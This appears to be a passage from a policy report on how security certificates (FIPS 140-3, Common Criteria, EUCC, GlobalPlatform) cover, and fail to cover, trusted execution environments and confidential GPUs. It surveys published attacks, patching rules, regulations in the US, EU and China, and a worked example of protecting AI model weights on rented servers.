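In phones, a serious flaw may also lie outside the evaluated scope. In 2022, researchers at Tel Aviv University showed that an attacker who controlled Android could recover keys protected by Samsung's Keymaster, a trusted application on Galaxy phones from the S8 to the S21. It is unclear whether any of these phones ran a certified version of Samsung's TEE. Even if they did, the flaw could have exposed keys without contradicting the certificate, because GlobalPlatform's profile excludes trusted applications.

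### One flaw can affect dozens of certificates

Vendors often build certified products from other certified products. A passport application, for example, may run on a certified operating system, which in turn runs on a certified chip. Vendors save money by reusing the chip's evaluation, but their products also inherit the chip's flaws.

*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced these dependencies by searching certification documents for the numbers of other certificates. About 62% of smart-card products reused at least one certified component. The certificate for an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw had the most dependents, with 77 other products relying on it directly or indirectly. The ten most widely used components together affected 196 products.

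These links can be hard to follow in an emergency. Infineon learned of ROCA in February 2017. An Austrian organisation sent a warning to EU governments on 20 June, but it named only two affected card platforms. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. The Estonian government did not realise that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online. To find every affected card, someone had to know that the shared library was the problem and search for all the chips that used it, because searching the certificates for the two named platforms would have missed the others.

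Similar confusion could arise with server hardware. If NIST withdrew a certificate for a small cryptographic module, customers would need to know which processors contained it. They would also need to know whether memory encryption or attestation relied on it, which AMD, for one, does not disclose.

### Attacks on server TEEs

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use a device that sits between the processor and its memory. The researchers estimated that the device for Battering RAM cost about $50 and the equipment for each of the others cost less than $1,000.

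Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel says in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that both attacks on SGX were specific to third-generation Xeon processors. The TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to DDR5, which newer servers use, and Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

TEE.fail could extract the key that Intel uses to vouch for a machine's attestation reports. An attacker with that key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine confidential one. On AMD's processors, the researchers defeated Ciphertext Hiding, a newer defence for encrypted memory. They also recovered signing keys from OpenSSL despite its code's protection against timing attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025).

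NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode relies on a confidential virtual machine on the server processor, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that they could therefore use the attack to break GPU attestation too. A hospital might see a valid report for an NVIDIA GPU and send patient records to a machine that the attacker can read.

AMD and Intel both replied that memory bus interposition attacks are outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. NVIDIA had already excluded the most elaborate physical attacks on its GPUs from its own threat model. That exclusion offers little reassurance here, because the attacker can tap the server's memory without attacking the GPU.

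The vendors' position is consistent with their technical documents but would surprise many customers. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists tapping the connections between components among the "basic" attacks that a TEE should resist, and the cloud provider's technicians have the easiest access to a server's memory. However, The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, though these are likely to be expensive.

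None of these attacks contradicted a certificate. AMD's FIPS certificates do not cover resistance to side-channel attacks, and no known certificate covered the memory encryption or isolation of a server TEE. If a vendor had obtained such a certificate on the assumption that only trusted staff could reach the machine, the evaluators could have ignored all three attacks.

These attacks would have threatened a certificate that did include physical attackers. Equipment that costs less than $1,000 adds few points to an attack's score, so evaluators could hardly have dismissed the attacks as too difficult.

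*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), by a different group, describes a software-only attack on "Milan", AMD's third-generation EPYC processor. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Because it needs no physical access, AMD can't point to physical security as a defence. The attack again contradicted neither the Genoa nor the Turin certificate, because they don't cover Milan. The paper adds that some attacks on memory, a class that includes the physical attacks of 2025, are possible through software alone. A threat model that excludes "physical attacks" may therefore exclude less than intended.

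### What the schemes do when a product changes or fails

Each scheme has a short procedure for small changes, a longer one for changes that affect security, and a way to end a certificate early.

| Scheme | Small change | Change that affects security | Flaw that nobody fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Maintenance, based on the vendor's impact analysis | Re-evaluation, which can reuse earlier results | The scheme can withdraw the certificate |
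| EUCC | Maintenance, or a patch procedure approved in advance | Re-evaluation | The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate |
| GlobalPlatform | Fast-track review without testing | Delta evaluation | GlobalPlatform can revoke the certificate and review products that rely on it |
| FIPS 140-3 | Update with little or no testing | Partial retest or a new validation | The CMVP can revoke the validation |

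Under Common Criteria, a vendor that makes a minor change writes an impact analysis report. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it publishes a short maintenance report and extends the certificate to the new version. The impact analysis stays secret.

Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance reports for products in which someone had found a flaw since certification. Some were troubling. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another used an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation, but gave their reasons only in the secret analysis. Customers may well be using that part of the product, but they cannot check the argument.

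In a reassessment, a laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis of an unchanged product with the latest attacks, to find out whether it still meets its requirements. This matters most for components, because new certificates keep relying on them. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the German and Dutch schemes require re-evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a chain of dependent products. The rule makes laboratories consider attacks that have become public since the last evaluation, but it would not have caught EUCLEAK, which about 80 evaluations missed.

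The EU regulation behind the EUCC gives vendors more explicit duties. A vendor that learns of a possible vulnerability in a certified product must analyse its impact and report the result to the certification body. If necessary, the vendor scores the attack to see whether it falls within the AVA_VAN level on the certificate. The certification body can suspend the certificate, initially for up to 42 days, while the vendor works on a remedy.

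Under the scoring rule, a TEE with an EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.3 only has to resist attacks that score up to 13 points. If a researcher publishes a real attack that scores 15, the vendor could truthfully report that the product still meets its requirements, even though customers may want a fix.

In the FIPS programme, revocation is more serious than a move to the Historical list, because US agencies can't rely on a revoked module even in an existing system. Most modules move to the Historical list for routine reasons, such as an expiry date or a new standard, so being on it doesn't mean that anyone has broken the module.

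Early withdrawal for a security flaw seems to be rare under Common Criteria. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates valid for less than a year, which suggests someone ended them early. Only two of those products had a published vulnerability. Schemes don't have to explain publicly why a certificate ended, so a buyer often can't tell a dangerous product from one the vendor stopped selling.

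### Should customers install the patch?

Patel describes the central problem as a choice between installing a security patch, which means leaving the certified version behind, and keeping the certified version with its known flaw. Patel argues that some organisations end up with patched machines that no longer match the certificate, and others with vulnerable machines that do.

Installing the patch is nearly always the sensible choice. A certificate is evidence that the product probably has no easily exploited flaws, and that evidence is weak once someone has published such a flaw. But an administrator may be required to use a validated module and may have an auditor who checks version numbers. The administrator can get into trouble immediately for breaking the rule, while an attack on the old version may never happen.

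Vendors can shorten the gap by having the fix evaluated quickly. Moghimi and colleagues told STMicroelectronics about TPM-Fail on 15 May 2019, and by 12 September they had confirmed that an updated chip resisted the attack. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* reports that the new firmware then passed evaluation by a laboratory and the French certification body. Intel, whose firmware TPM had a similar flaw, took from 1 February to 12 November to release its update.

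Infineon had a working patch for EUCLEAK about three months after Roche reported the flaw in April 2024. To Roche's knowledge, the patched library had not passed a Common Criteria evaluation by September, when he published. Most devices could not have used the patch, because nobody can update a chip's cryptographic library after it leaves the factory. Yubico, whose security keys contained the chip, switched to its own library in May 2024. Customers with older keys had to replace them or accept the risk, which Roche considered small for most people, since an attacker would first have to get hold of the key and open it.

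Certified versions can also stay the same for a long time. *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI ST33TPHF2XI2C Security Target* (Collart, 2026) covers a related chip from STMicroelectronics. The first version of the document, from May 2022, covered firmware 1.769, and the May 2026 revision covers 1.771 and 2.771. If the company released any firmware between those dates, customers who installed it may have been running a version that neither document covered.

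The schemes and their users have tried several policies to get around the problem:

- The EUCC lets a vendor include its patching process in the original evaluation. If a patch fixes a critical vulnerability, the vendor can release it at once and send it to the laboratory within five working days, so the re-evaluation happens while customers are already using the fix.
- The CMVP has a special type of submission for changes that fix a published vulnerability. The laboratory concentrates on what has changed, but the patched module is not validated until the CMVP accepts it.
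- FedRAMP allows cloud providers to follow the stream of updates to a validated module, so they can install a patched version before it has its own certificate.
- A vendor can draw a narrow boundary, as AMD did for its coprocessor, so that most patches fall outside the validation.

The EUCC's approach deals with the problem most directly, because customers no longer have to wait for the paperwork before installing a patch. They do have to trust the vendor until a laboratory has examined it, since a hurried patch can introduce a new flaw. The evaluation of the patching process reduces this risk a little by showing, for instance, that the product will reject a patch the vendor didn't sign.

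This approach would suit server TEEs reasonably well, because their firmware changes often and a vendor could have its update mechanism evaluated together with the first version. It would work less well for fixes that change the isolation itself, because the laboratory might need to repeat much of its original work each time.

### How attestation speeds up recovery

Intel has a faster process, which does not involve a laboratory, for handling flaws in SGX and TDX. It calls this trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, after the set of components that a TEE's security depends on.

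1. Intel prepares new firmware and gives it to server makers and cloud providers, usually before it makes the flaw public.
2. When it discloses the flaw, Intel publishes new reference data with the lowest version of each component that contains the fix.
3. The customer's software compares each machine's attestation report with the reference data. If a machine lacks the fix, the result is "out of date".
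4. After the update, the machine gets attestation keys tied to the new version, which the old firmware cannot use.

Customers can use the new reference data from the day of disclosure or choose a standard track, which has usually followed about six weeks later and gives cloud providers time to update their servers. Either way, a hospital can find out within days or weeks that a rented machine has old firmware, and its software can refuse to send patient records. By comparison, even a fast revalidation under FIPS 140-3 can take months.

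Patel would like every certified product to have a command that shows whether it is still in its certified configuration. Server TEEs already have most of what this needs, since an attestation report contains the firmware versions, but they lack a link to a certificate. Intel's reference data list the versions Intel considers safe, and a certification body could publish similar data for the versions a laboratory has examined. A customer's software could then check both lists before sending any secrets.

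TCB recovery has weaknesses that certification doesn't. Intel decides what counts as a flaw and how serious it is, and no independent body reviews the fix. The process also starts only after someone has found a flaw and told Intel, whereas in certification a laboratory is supposed to look for flaws before the product goes on sale.

It also depends on the secrecy of the attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes this problem on AMD's processors, which also tie their attestation keys to firmware versions. Each key comes from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers. An attacker who has extracted the secret from a Milan processor can calculate the key for the newest firmware and sign a report that the machine is up to date, whatever it is running. New firmware can fix the flaw that the attacker used, but the attacker will still know the chip's secret.

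Intel treats the TEE.fail attack as out of scope, so it has no fixed version to put in the reference data. A machine with a probe on its memory can therefore have the latest firmware and pass every check.

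## Which regulators and buyers rely on these certificates?

The strictest rule applies to US federal agencies, whose cryptography must be FIPS-validated when it protects federal data. European law requires certificates for devices that make legally binding signatures, and the European Commission can extend the requirement to smart cards and hardware security modules. The main US and EU rules don't require anyone to certify the isolation in a server TEE. EU product law mentions TEEs but will let many chipmakers assess their own products. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for attestation.

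### US federal agencies and their cloud providers

FedRAMP (2025) sets out the agencies' duty, which also covers systems that contractors run for them, in its policy on cryptographic modules. The policy mistakenly attributes module validation to NIST's CAVP, which tests only algorithms, instead of its CMVP. A FIPS certificate satisfies the duty for whatever is inside the module's boundary, but a Common Criteria or GlobalPlatform certificate doesn't satisfy it, however thorough the evaluation.

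Agencies must also install security patches, which can conflict with the requirement to use validated modules. FedRAMP's policy distinguishes a "validated module stream", which contains only validated patches, from an "update stream", which contains the newest patches whether or not they have been validated. When a validated version has a known vulnerability, FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream. The provider must keep proof that updated major versions were submitted to the CMVP within six months of release, and must not describe its modules to FedRAMP as "FIPS compliant".

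The software project Bouncy Castle (2025) responded by offering an update stream for its validated modules. It tells users they can install patches as long as the cryptographic functions stay the same. FedRAMP goes further and usually prefers a patched version to one with known defects, even if the patch changes the tested functions.

FedRAMP has since rewritten the rules. Under *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), launched on 24 June, the requirement depends on the provider's class of certification. According to a May preview, *Using Cryptographic Modules* (2026), providers in Classes A and B *may* use validated modules or their update streams, those in Class C *should*, and those in Class D *must*. Every provider has to list the modules that protect federal customer data and state whether each one is validated. The rules already apply to new applicants on FedRAMP's newer track, 20x. They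 become compulsory for everyone else in January 2027, with some grace periods after that.

Providers never needed permission to use validated modules, so in practice "may" means that a Class B provider can use unvalidated cryptography if it discloses this. But FedRAMP's rules are for providers, and they presumably don't cancel the agency's own duty. An agency that chooses a Class B service still has to read the list and decide whether the modules protecting its data are good enough.

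On 5 October 2026, FedRAMP added a note excluding new algorithms from update streams. If an update adds an algorithm that was not in the validated module, the provider can't treat that algorithm as covered by the old certificate. This matters for the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, because few validated modules include the new algorithms, such as ML-KEM, yet.

### An agency that runs a model on a confidential GPU

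Suppose a tax agency runs an AI model over tax returns on a rented H100, and the provider holds a Class D certification. FedRAMP links its cryptographic rule to controls for data in transit and stored data, among others, but to none specifically for data in use. The provider can meet those controls with validated software that encrypts the network connection and the disks, so the agency doesn't have to turn on the GPU's confidential mode.

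If a provider turns the mode on as an extra precaution, the H100's FIPS certificate hardly matters, because the 2025 policy allows unvalidated modules for layers of encryption that the controls don't require, as long as the provider documents them.

The answer changes if the agency relies on the mode to keep the provider's staff from accessing the returns. The encryption between the processor and the GPU then protects federal data, and NIST treats data under unvalidated cryptography as plaintext. The agency must confirm that the security policy for certificate 5446 covers that link. It also needs a validated module behind the processor's memory encryption, which AMD's Turin certificate does not appear to provide. With a Blackwell GPU, the agency could not meet the first requirement, because that GPU has no known certificate.

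An agency can comply more easily if it treats confidential computing as an extra protection than if it depends on the technology. Either way, no US rule requires anyone to test whether the isolation works.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C* defines "Government ready" as the company's own designation for selected software that meets the requirements for uses up to FedRAMP High, so the label is not a certificate for a GPU.

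### Defence contractors and national security systems

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Defense Department's programme for checking its contractors' security. It certifies organisations, not products. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024) requires certain contractors to reach a particular level before they can win a contract. A companion rule (Federal Register, 2025) put the programme into defence contracts. Enforcement at Level 2 starts on 10 November 2026, according to Miller's *FIPS-Validated Encryption for CMMC*.

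At that level, contractors need FIPS-validated cryptography to protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. The module that runs the encryption must have passed validation, even if it uses an approved algorithm. But ND-ISAC's *SC.L2-3.13.11*, guidance from the defence industry's information-sharing body, limits the requirement to information that a contractor sends or stores outside its protected environment. Encryption for other purposes inside that environment doesn't need validation.

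This limit affects whether a confidential GPU needs a certificate. If a contractor keeps its own H100 in a locked server room, the link between processor and GPU is inside the protected environment, so an assessor has little reason to ask for one. If the contractor rents the GPU, the need for a certificate depends on whether the contractor and its assessor count the provider's server as part of that environment. A contractor that wants confidential computing because it distrusts the provider would have difficulty arguing that the server should count.

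The Defense Department also makes some allowance for patches. *Navigating Temporary Deficiencies in FIPS 140-3 Validation for Updates to SPAs*, from Redspin, a firm that assesses contractors, explains that a module can lose its validated status through a patch and still score as "implemented" if the contractor has a clear plan for regaining compliance.

A separate policy, CNSSP 11, covers national security systems, which handle intelligence and military work. Commercial products that provide security in these systems have to meet NIAP's requirements, and buyers normally choose from NIAP's list of evaluated products. A hypervisor or an operating system can be listed, but a server TEE can't be listed for its confidential computing functions without a profile for secure remote execution. A European certificate based on the vendor's own security target probably wouldn't get it listed.

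### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation 2024/482, which created the EUCC, sets the rules for vendors that want a certificate but doesn't require anyone to get one. Other laws can refer to the regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* amended it in December 2025, clarifying how a laboratory can reassess an unchanged product if threats change after certification. If the product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate.

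The most important law that refers to the EUCC is the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which covers almost all hardware and software that connects to a device or network. How strictly it regulates a product depends on the product's core function. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the product categories, and the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) covers how to show compliance.

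| Category | Examples | How the manufacturer shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Important, Class I | Processors and custom chips with security functions, operating systems, boot managers | Its own assessment if it follows the official standards; otherwise a certificate or an outside assessor |
| Important, Class II | Hypervisors, tamper-resistant processors designed for AVA_VAN.2 or AVA_VAN.3 | An outside assessor or a certificate |
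| Critical | Hardware security modules, payment terminals, smart cards, TPMs | A certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for Class II |

The Commission lists "trusted execution environment" among the security functions that can put a chip in Class I. A server processor with SEV-SNP or TDX fits the description well, because it does central processing and its security functions protect other companies' software. A GPU is harder to place, because it doesn't do central processing and the Commission gives no example showing whether it counts as a custom chip. A finished server doesn't fall into Class I merely because it contains such a processor, although its manufacturer has to consider the processor's security.

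A hypervisor is in Class II, so it faces a stricter procedure than the processor. The categories make sense for ordinary servers, where the hypervisor keeps customers apart. They fit confidential computing badly, because there the processor has the more important job of protecting customers from the hypervisor.

Hardware that a cloud company designs for its own data centres, like AWS's Nitro cards, may not have to go through these procedures. The CRA applies to products placed on the market, and AWS rents out computing time but does not sell the cards.

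### What the chip standard would test

The Class I route depends on unfinished standards. CENELEC, a European standards body, published a draft of *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* in January 2026. The draft has requirements for secure start-up, updates, storage and cryptography, and one for isolation between the parts of a system. If the final version keeps the isolation requirement, chipmakers will have to assess isolation, which no FIPS validation covers.

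But the draft covers only products that claim AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, or no AVA_VAN level at all. A separate draft, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), covers AVA_VAN.2 and AVA_VAN.3. It applies to chips designed to resist tampering, and makers of server processors have shown little interest in claiming tamper resistance. AMD or Intel will therefore probably check its own isolation against a weak attacker. That is better than no requirement, but a hospital that doesn't trust its cloud provider would learn little from it.

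The timetable is tight, since the law applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The first standard to support it was published on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and CENELEC expects to publish the processor standard in February 2027. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu points out that manufacturers can rely on a standard only after the EU's Official Journal cites it. If the citation came late, makers of Class I chips would need a certificate or an outside assessor after all.

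Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, whether or not the product has a certificate.

### When would an EUCC certificate count?

The Commission plans a further act, due in the last quarter of 2026, to specify when an EUCC certificate counts as evidence of compliance with the CRA. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation on secure elements, warns that the CRA covers the whole product for its whole life, while a target of evaluation may be only part of the product. To claim that the certificate shows compliance, the manufacturer has to close this gap with a wider security target or protection profile. A target of evaluation as narrow as AMD's FIPS boundaries would be poorly suited to showing CRA compliance.

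Article 8 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Critical products with digital elements*, only gives the Commission the power to require a European certificate for critical products, at level "substantial" or higher. Until the Commission uses that power, a manufacturer can go to an outside assessor instead. The law firm CMS overstates the law in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, which says that these products must have a certificate, with other procedures as a fallback if no scheme applies.

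### Signatures, identity wallets and banks

The EU's eIDAS regulation (910/2014) gives a "qualified" electronic signature the same legal force as a handwritten one. The device that holds the signing key needs a certificate, usually from a Common Criteria evaluation against a European profile for signature devices. A certificate against GlobalPlatform's TEE profile is not a substitute, because that profile has different requirements.

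A 2024 amendment to eIDAS requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallets must also be certified and reach assurance level "high", which means resisting attackers of high attack potential. A phone TEE certified to GlobalPlatform's profile has to resist only Enhanced-Basic attackers, so a wallet has to keep its most important keys somewhere stronger, such as a secure element or a remote hardware security module. The eIDAS articles on certification cover signature devices and wallets but don't mention TEEs.

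The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Its detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, require firms to encrypt data in use "where necessary". A firm that can't must process the data in a separate and protected environment or take equivalent measures. This comes close to describing confidential computing, although the rule doesn't mention TEEs or require a certificate. A bank could present a confidential virtual machine as its way of complying. A certificate would help it persuade a supervisor, but the bank would still have to show that the whole arrangement suits its risks.

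### Payments, film, health and China

Sector rules often predate confidential computing on servers. They tend either to require approval of a specific device or to let private contracts determine what evidence is needed.

| Sector | Requirement | Would a TEE certificate satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card PINs | Under PCI's PIN rules, the hardware security modules that process PINs need PCI approval or FIPS validation at Level 3 or above | No |
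| Payments by phone | EMVCo, which the card networks own, evaluates payment software and the phone components it relies on | It can support the evaluation |
| Film and video | Google's Widevine system, at its highest level, requires phones to decrypt and process video inside a TEE | Not by itself; the phone maker has to meet Google's terms |
| US health data | Federal guidance sets encryption standards for stored and transmitted records | No |
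| German patient records | gematik, the national digital health agency, requires processing that shuts out the system's operator | Not by itself |
| Commercial cryptography in China | Products on an official list need Chinese testing and certification | No, if the certificate is foreign |

The 2009 US health guidance gives hospitals a strong incentive to encrypt records to its stated standards. If someone steals the encrypted records and the key is safe, the hospital does not have to notify patients of a breach. The guidance accepts FIPS-validated methods for data in transit but gives no equivalent for data in use. A hospital that runs a model in a confidential virtual machine therefore can't count on the exemption if records leak from memory, whatever certificates the processor has.

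Germany comes closest to what the hospital in these examples wants. gematik requires operators of the national electronic patient record to process records in a *Vertrauenswürdige Ausführungsumgebung*, literally a "trusted execution environment", with technical barriers that keep even the operator's administrators away from the data. gematik is very unlikely to have required a Common Criteria certificate for the processor, because the record was already in nationwide use in October 2025, when ANSSI knew of no server TEE that had one.

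China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, requires operators of critical infrastructure to use commercial cryptography that meets Chinese rules and to have it assessed. China has its own standard for cryptographic modules, GM/T 0028, with four levels like those of FIPS 140. A Chinese bank that wanted certified cryptography in a GPU could not use the H100's US certificate.

### Rules for AI developers

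AI developers have another reason to use TEEs, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has the model. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, agree to protect unreleased weights during use by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate". The TEEs must be hardware-based and attested, but the code does not require them to be certified.

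The code is voluntary, and its security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, according to the text reproduced at cop-reader.pages.dev. Because of the words "as appropriate", developers could also argue that confidential computing is unsuitable for a particular model. Developers that don't sign can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

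The code's description of attackers suggests what level of certification a TEE would need. It defines a non-state outside threat as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no initial access to the target. On the general Common Criteria scale, an attack that takes three months scores 10 points, experts in several fields add 8, and specialised equipment adds 4. The total of 22 falls in the High band, which only AVA_VAN.5 requires a product to resist. If access to the machine were moderately difficult, the score would rise to 26, and no level would require resistance to the attack. A developer therefore can't assume that a TEE certified at AVA_VAN.3 would stop such a group.

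The code partly makes up for this because developers also agree to limit physical access to data centres, inspect the sites and check the backgrounds of employees with access to the weights. A developer with its own data centre can do all of this, which lowers the risk of someone attaching a probe to the memory bus. A developer that rents servers has to rely on the provider for much of it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights against theft. The law lets developers choose the method and does not require certified hardware or attestation.

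### Should regulators rely on certificates?

The case for certificates is mostly practical. A purchasing officer with no training in cryptography can look up a certificate number on NIST's list and check that the version matches the one on offer. The test is the same for every vendor, and a losing bidder can't easily dispute the result. A government couldn't run its purchasing by asking each office to judge whether a chip's random number generator is sound. Requiring certificates also creates demand for certified products, which is probably why AMD and NVIDIA sought FIPS validation.

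Some of the best criticism comes from within the US government. FedRAMP argues in its 2025 policy that validation status alone leaves out most of what determines the risk: what the module does, how much data it protects, how sensitive the data is, and whether the module has known vulnerabilities. It also worries that a strict rule could lead providers to leave out encryption altogether. Encrypting an internal connection with an unvalidated module creates a compliance problem, while leaving the connection unencrypted may not. If government customers need different modules from everyone else, providers also have to maintain separate government versions of their services, which adds complexity.

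For cryptography, the update-stream rule reasonably addresses the complaint about old versions. The purchasing officer still has a list to check, and the provider can fix a flaw without waiting for the CMVP. An unvalidated patch can still do harm, so FedRAMP strongly prefers algorithms that have passed the CAVP's automated tests, which a vendor can repeat for each release.

The complaint about narrow scope is harder to answer. A module that checks one signature at start-up can satisfy a rule requiring "validated cryptography", if that is the only cryptography the buyer relies on in the chip. An official who sees the certificate number beside the words "confidential computing" could easily think the certificate covers more. Requiring a certified TEE instead would not help yet, because a buyer of AI servers might find no product that qualified. The EU's AI code avoids this problem because it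 calls for attestation, which server processors and GPUs already provide. Its signatories then depend on the manufacturer's assurance that the attested version is secure.

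## How can a buyer judge a system that no single certificate covers?

A buyer can list the parts that have to work, look for evidence about each one, and examine how they depend on one another. On a rented machine with a confidential GPU, much of the cryptography may be certified, but the isolation between customer and provider isn't. Attestation, published security reviews and the supplier's answers to questions can provide some of the missing evidence.

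Suppose a company has trained an AI model and wants to run it in the cloud without letting the provider copy the weights. It rents a server with one AMD EPYC "Genoa" processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

### The parts that have to hold

1. The company encrypts the weights on its own premises and uploads the file.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. AMD's isolation firmware and memory encryption are meant to keep the hypervisor out of it.
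3. The guest operating system loads NVIDIA's driver, which sets up an encrypted link to the GPU.
4. The virtual machine sends attestation reports for the processor and the GPU to an attestation service, which compares them with the company's policy.
5. If the reports pass, a key store releases the decryption key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over the link to the GPU.

Certificates are easiest to find for the guest operating system's cryptography. NIST's list for February 2026 includes Ubuntu 24.04's GnuTLS library, sec-certs records a certificate dated 28 July for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9's kernel cryptography, and atsec lists one from June for Oracle Linux 9's OpenSSL module.

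Validated key stores are also on sale. Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* describes a hardware security module whose validated version, 7.15.1, came out in August 2026. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* announces another, for which existing customers need to upgrade their firmware to get the validated version. The cloud provider's key service may use different hardware, so the company needs that hardware's certificate number.

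| Part | Certificate | What it covers | Version condition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic coprocessor | FIPS 4941, Level 1 | One signature check at start-up | 0000000DFIPS2001, on one of seven processor models | The module stops before the virtual machine starts |
| Isolation firmware | None known | – | AMD's latest fixes | No certified test of whether it keeps the hypervisor out |
| Memory encryption | None known | – | Depends on the processor | No certified test of the encryption, or of resistance to probes |
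| Guest operating system and library | FIPS, such as 5163 or 5445 | The library's cryptography | Exact module version, in approved mode | The keys are in memory that only uncertified parts protect |
| GPU | FIPS 5446, Level 2 | A module in the H100 | Firmware named in the security policy | The barriers around GPU memory |
| Driver | None known | – | A combination that NVIDIA supports | It handles the weights unencrypted |
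| Link between processor and GPU | Perhaps 5446, at the GPU's end | Encryption, if the policy lists it | GPU firmware and driver | The driver encrypts at the other end, outside the GPU |
| Attestation service | None known | – | Current policy and reference values | A bad policy lets a bad machine through |
| Key store | FIPS, often Level 3 | Storage and use of keys | Firmware named on the certificate | It releases the key to any machine the service approves |

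A buyer can infer little about the isolation firmware in the second row from the module validation in the first. On 13 October 2025, AMD disclosed that an attacker with administrator rights could write to the RMP while SEV-SNP was starting up, according to *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn. The RMP is the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, so the attacker could undermine the integrity of a customer's data. The flaw affected Milan, Genoa and Turin processors, and AMD issued firmware updates. The history on NIST's page for the Genoa certificate lists only the original validation in January 2025. A server can run the validated module with or without the fix.

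### Why don't certified parts make a certified whole?

Even if every row had a certificate, the deployment as a whole would not be certified, because each certificate relies on conditions that another part has to meet. For example, Red Hat's kernel module relies on the operating system to protect its keys, and the operating system relies on the isolation firmware, which is not certified.

Parts can also fail in combination even when each one works as certified. According to NVIDIA, the H100's confidential mode can be off, on, or replaced by a developer mode that imitates it without its security protections. The company might test its software in developer mode and then forget to make its attestation policy reject that mode. The GPU would report its state correctly, the attestation service would apply the policy it was given, and the key store would release the key to an approved machine.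 The weights would then be on an unprotected GPU, although every certificate would still be accurate.

Common Criteria has a method for this problem called composite evaluation, which the smart card industry developed and CC:2022 added to the standard. One laboratory first evaluates the bottom layer, usually a chip, and writes a report for the next laboratory that summarises the attacks it tried and lists the chip's requirements for the software above it. The second laboratory checks that the software meets those requirements and that the two security targets are compatible, then attacks the combination. For example, if a chip resists attacks that measure its power use only when the software calls a particular routine, the second laboratory checks that the software calls it.

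In the company's deployment, the processor and its isolation firmware would be the bottom layer, with the guest operating system on top. But no certificate exists for that bottom layer, and AMD's FIPS certificate can't fill the gap because it doesn't cover isolation. The GPU also doesn't fit neatly into these layers, since it works beside the processor and each has to trust the other. AMD, NVIDIA and the cloud provider would need to share confidential attack results. Somebody would also have to apply for the certificate, and the obvious applicant is the cloud provider, whose access the company wants to block.

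A server maker could apply for certification instead, but only for one fixed configuration of firmware and drivers. Common Criteria also has "composed" packages for combining two separately evaluated products, but these cover resistance only to attackers with at most Enhanced-Basic attack potential.

For now, the closest thing to a check of the whole system is a form from the vendor, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. It records a deployment layer by layer, from the motherboard to the key-release policy, and names who supplies the evidence for each layer. Its example is a self-hosted server with a different NVIDIA GPU, but most of the form would suit an H100. The tests check that the virtual machine boots, attestation succeeds, the key store releases a test key and the model answers requests. Passing them shows that the parts work together but doesn't establish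 that the system would keep an attacker out.

The form is still useful because a vendor may support only certain combinations of hardware and software. The 2024 edition of NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* described a "very specific" set of supported combinations for the H100. For AMD processors, it listed version 5.19 of the Linux kernel on both the host and the guest. A company that updated either kernel to get a security fix could end up with an unsupported combination.

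### Is the running version the certified one?

In principle, the company can answer this question in four steps:

1. It copies the tested models, versions and conditions from NIST's certificate page and the security policy.
2. It requests a new attestation report that includes a random number of its own choosing, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
3. It checks the signatures back to the manufacturer.
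4. It compares the versions in the report with those on the certificate.

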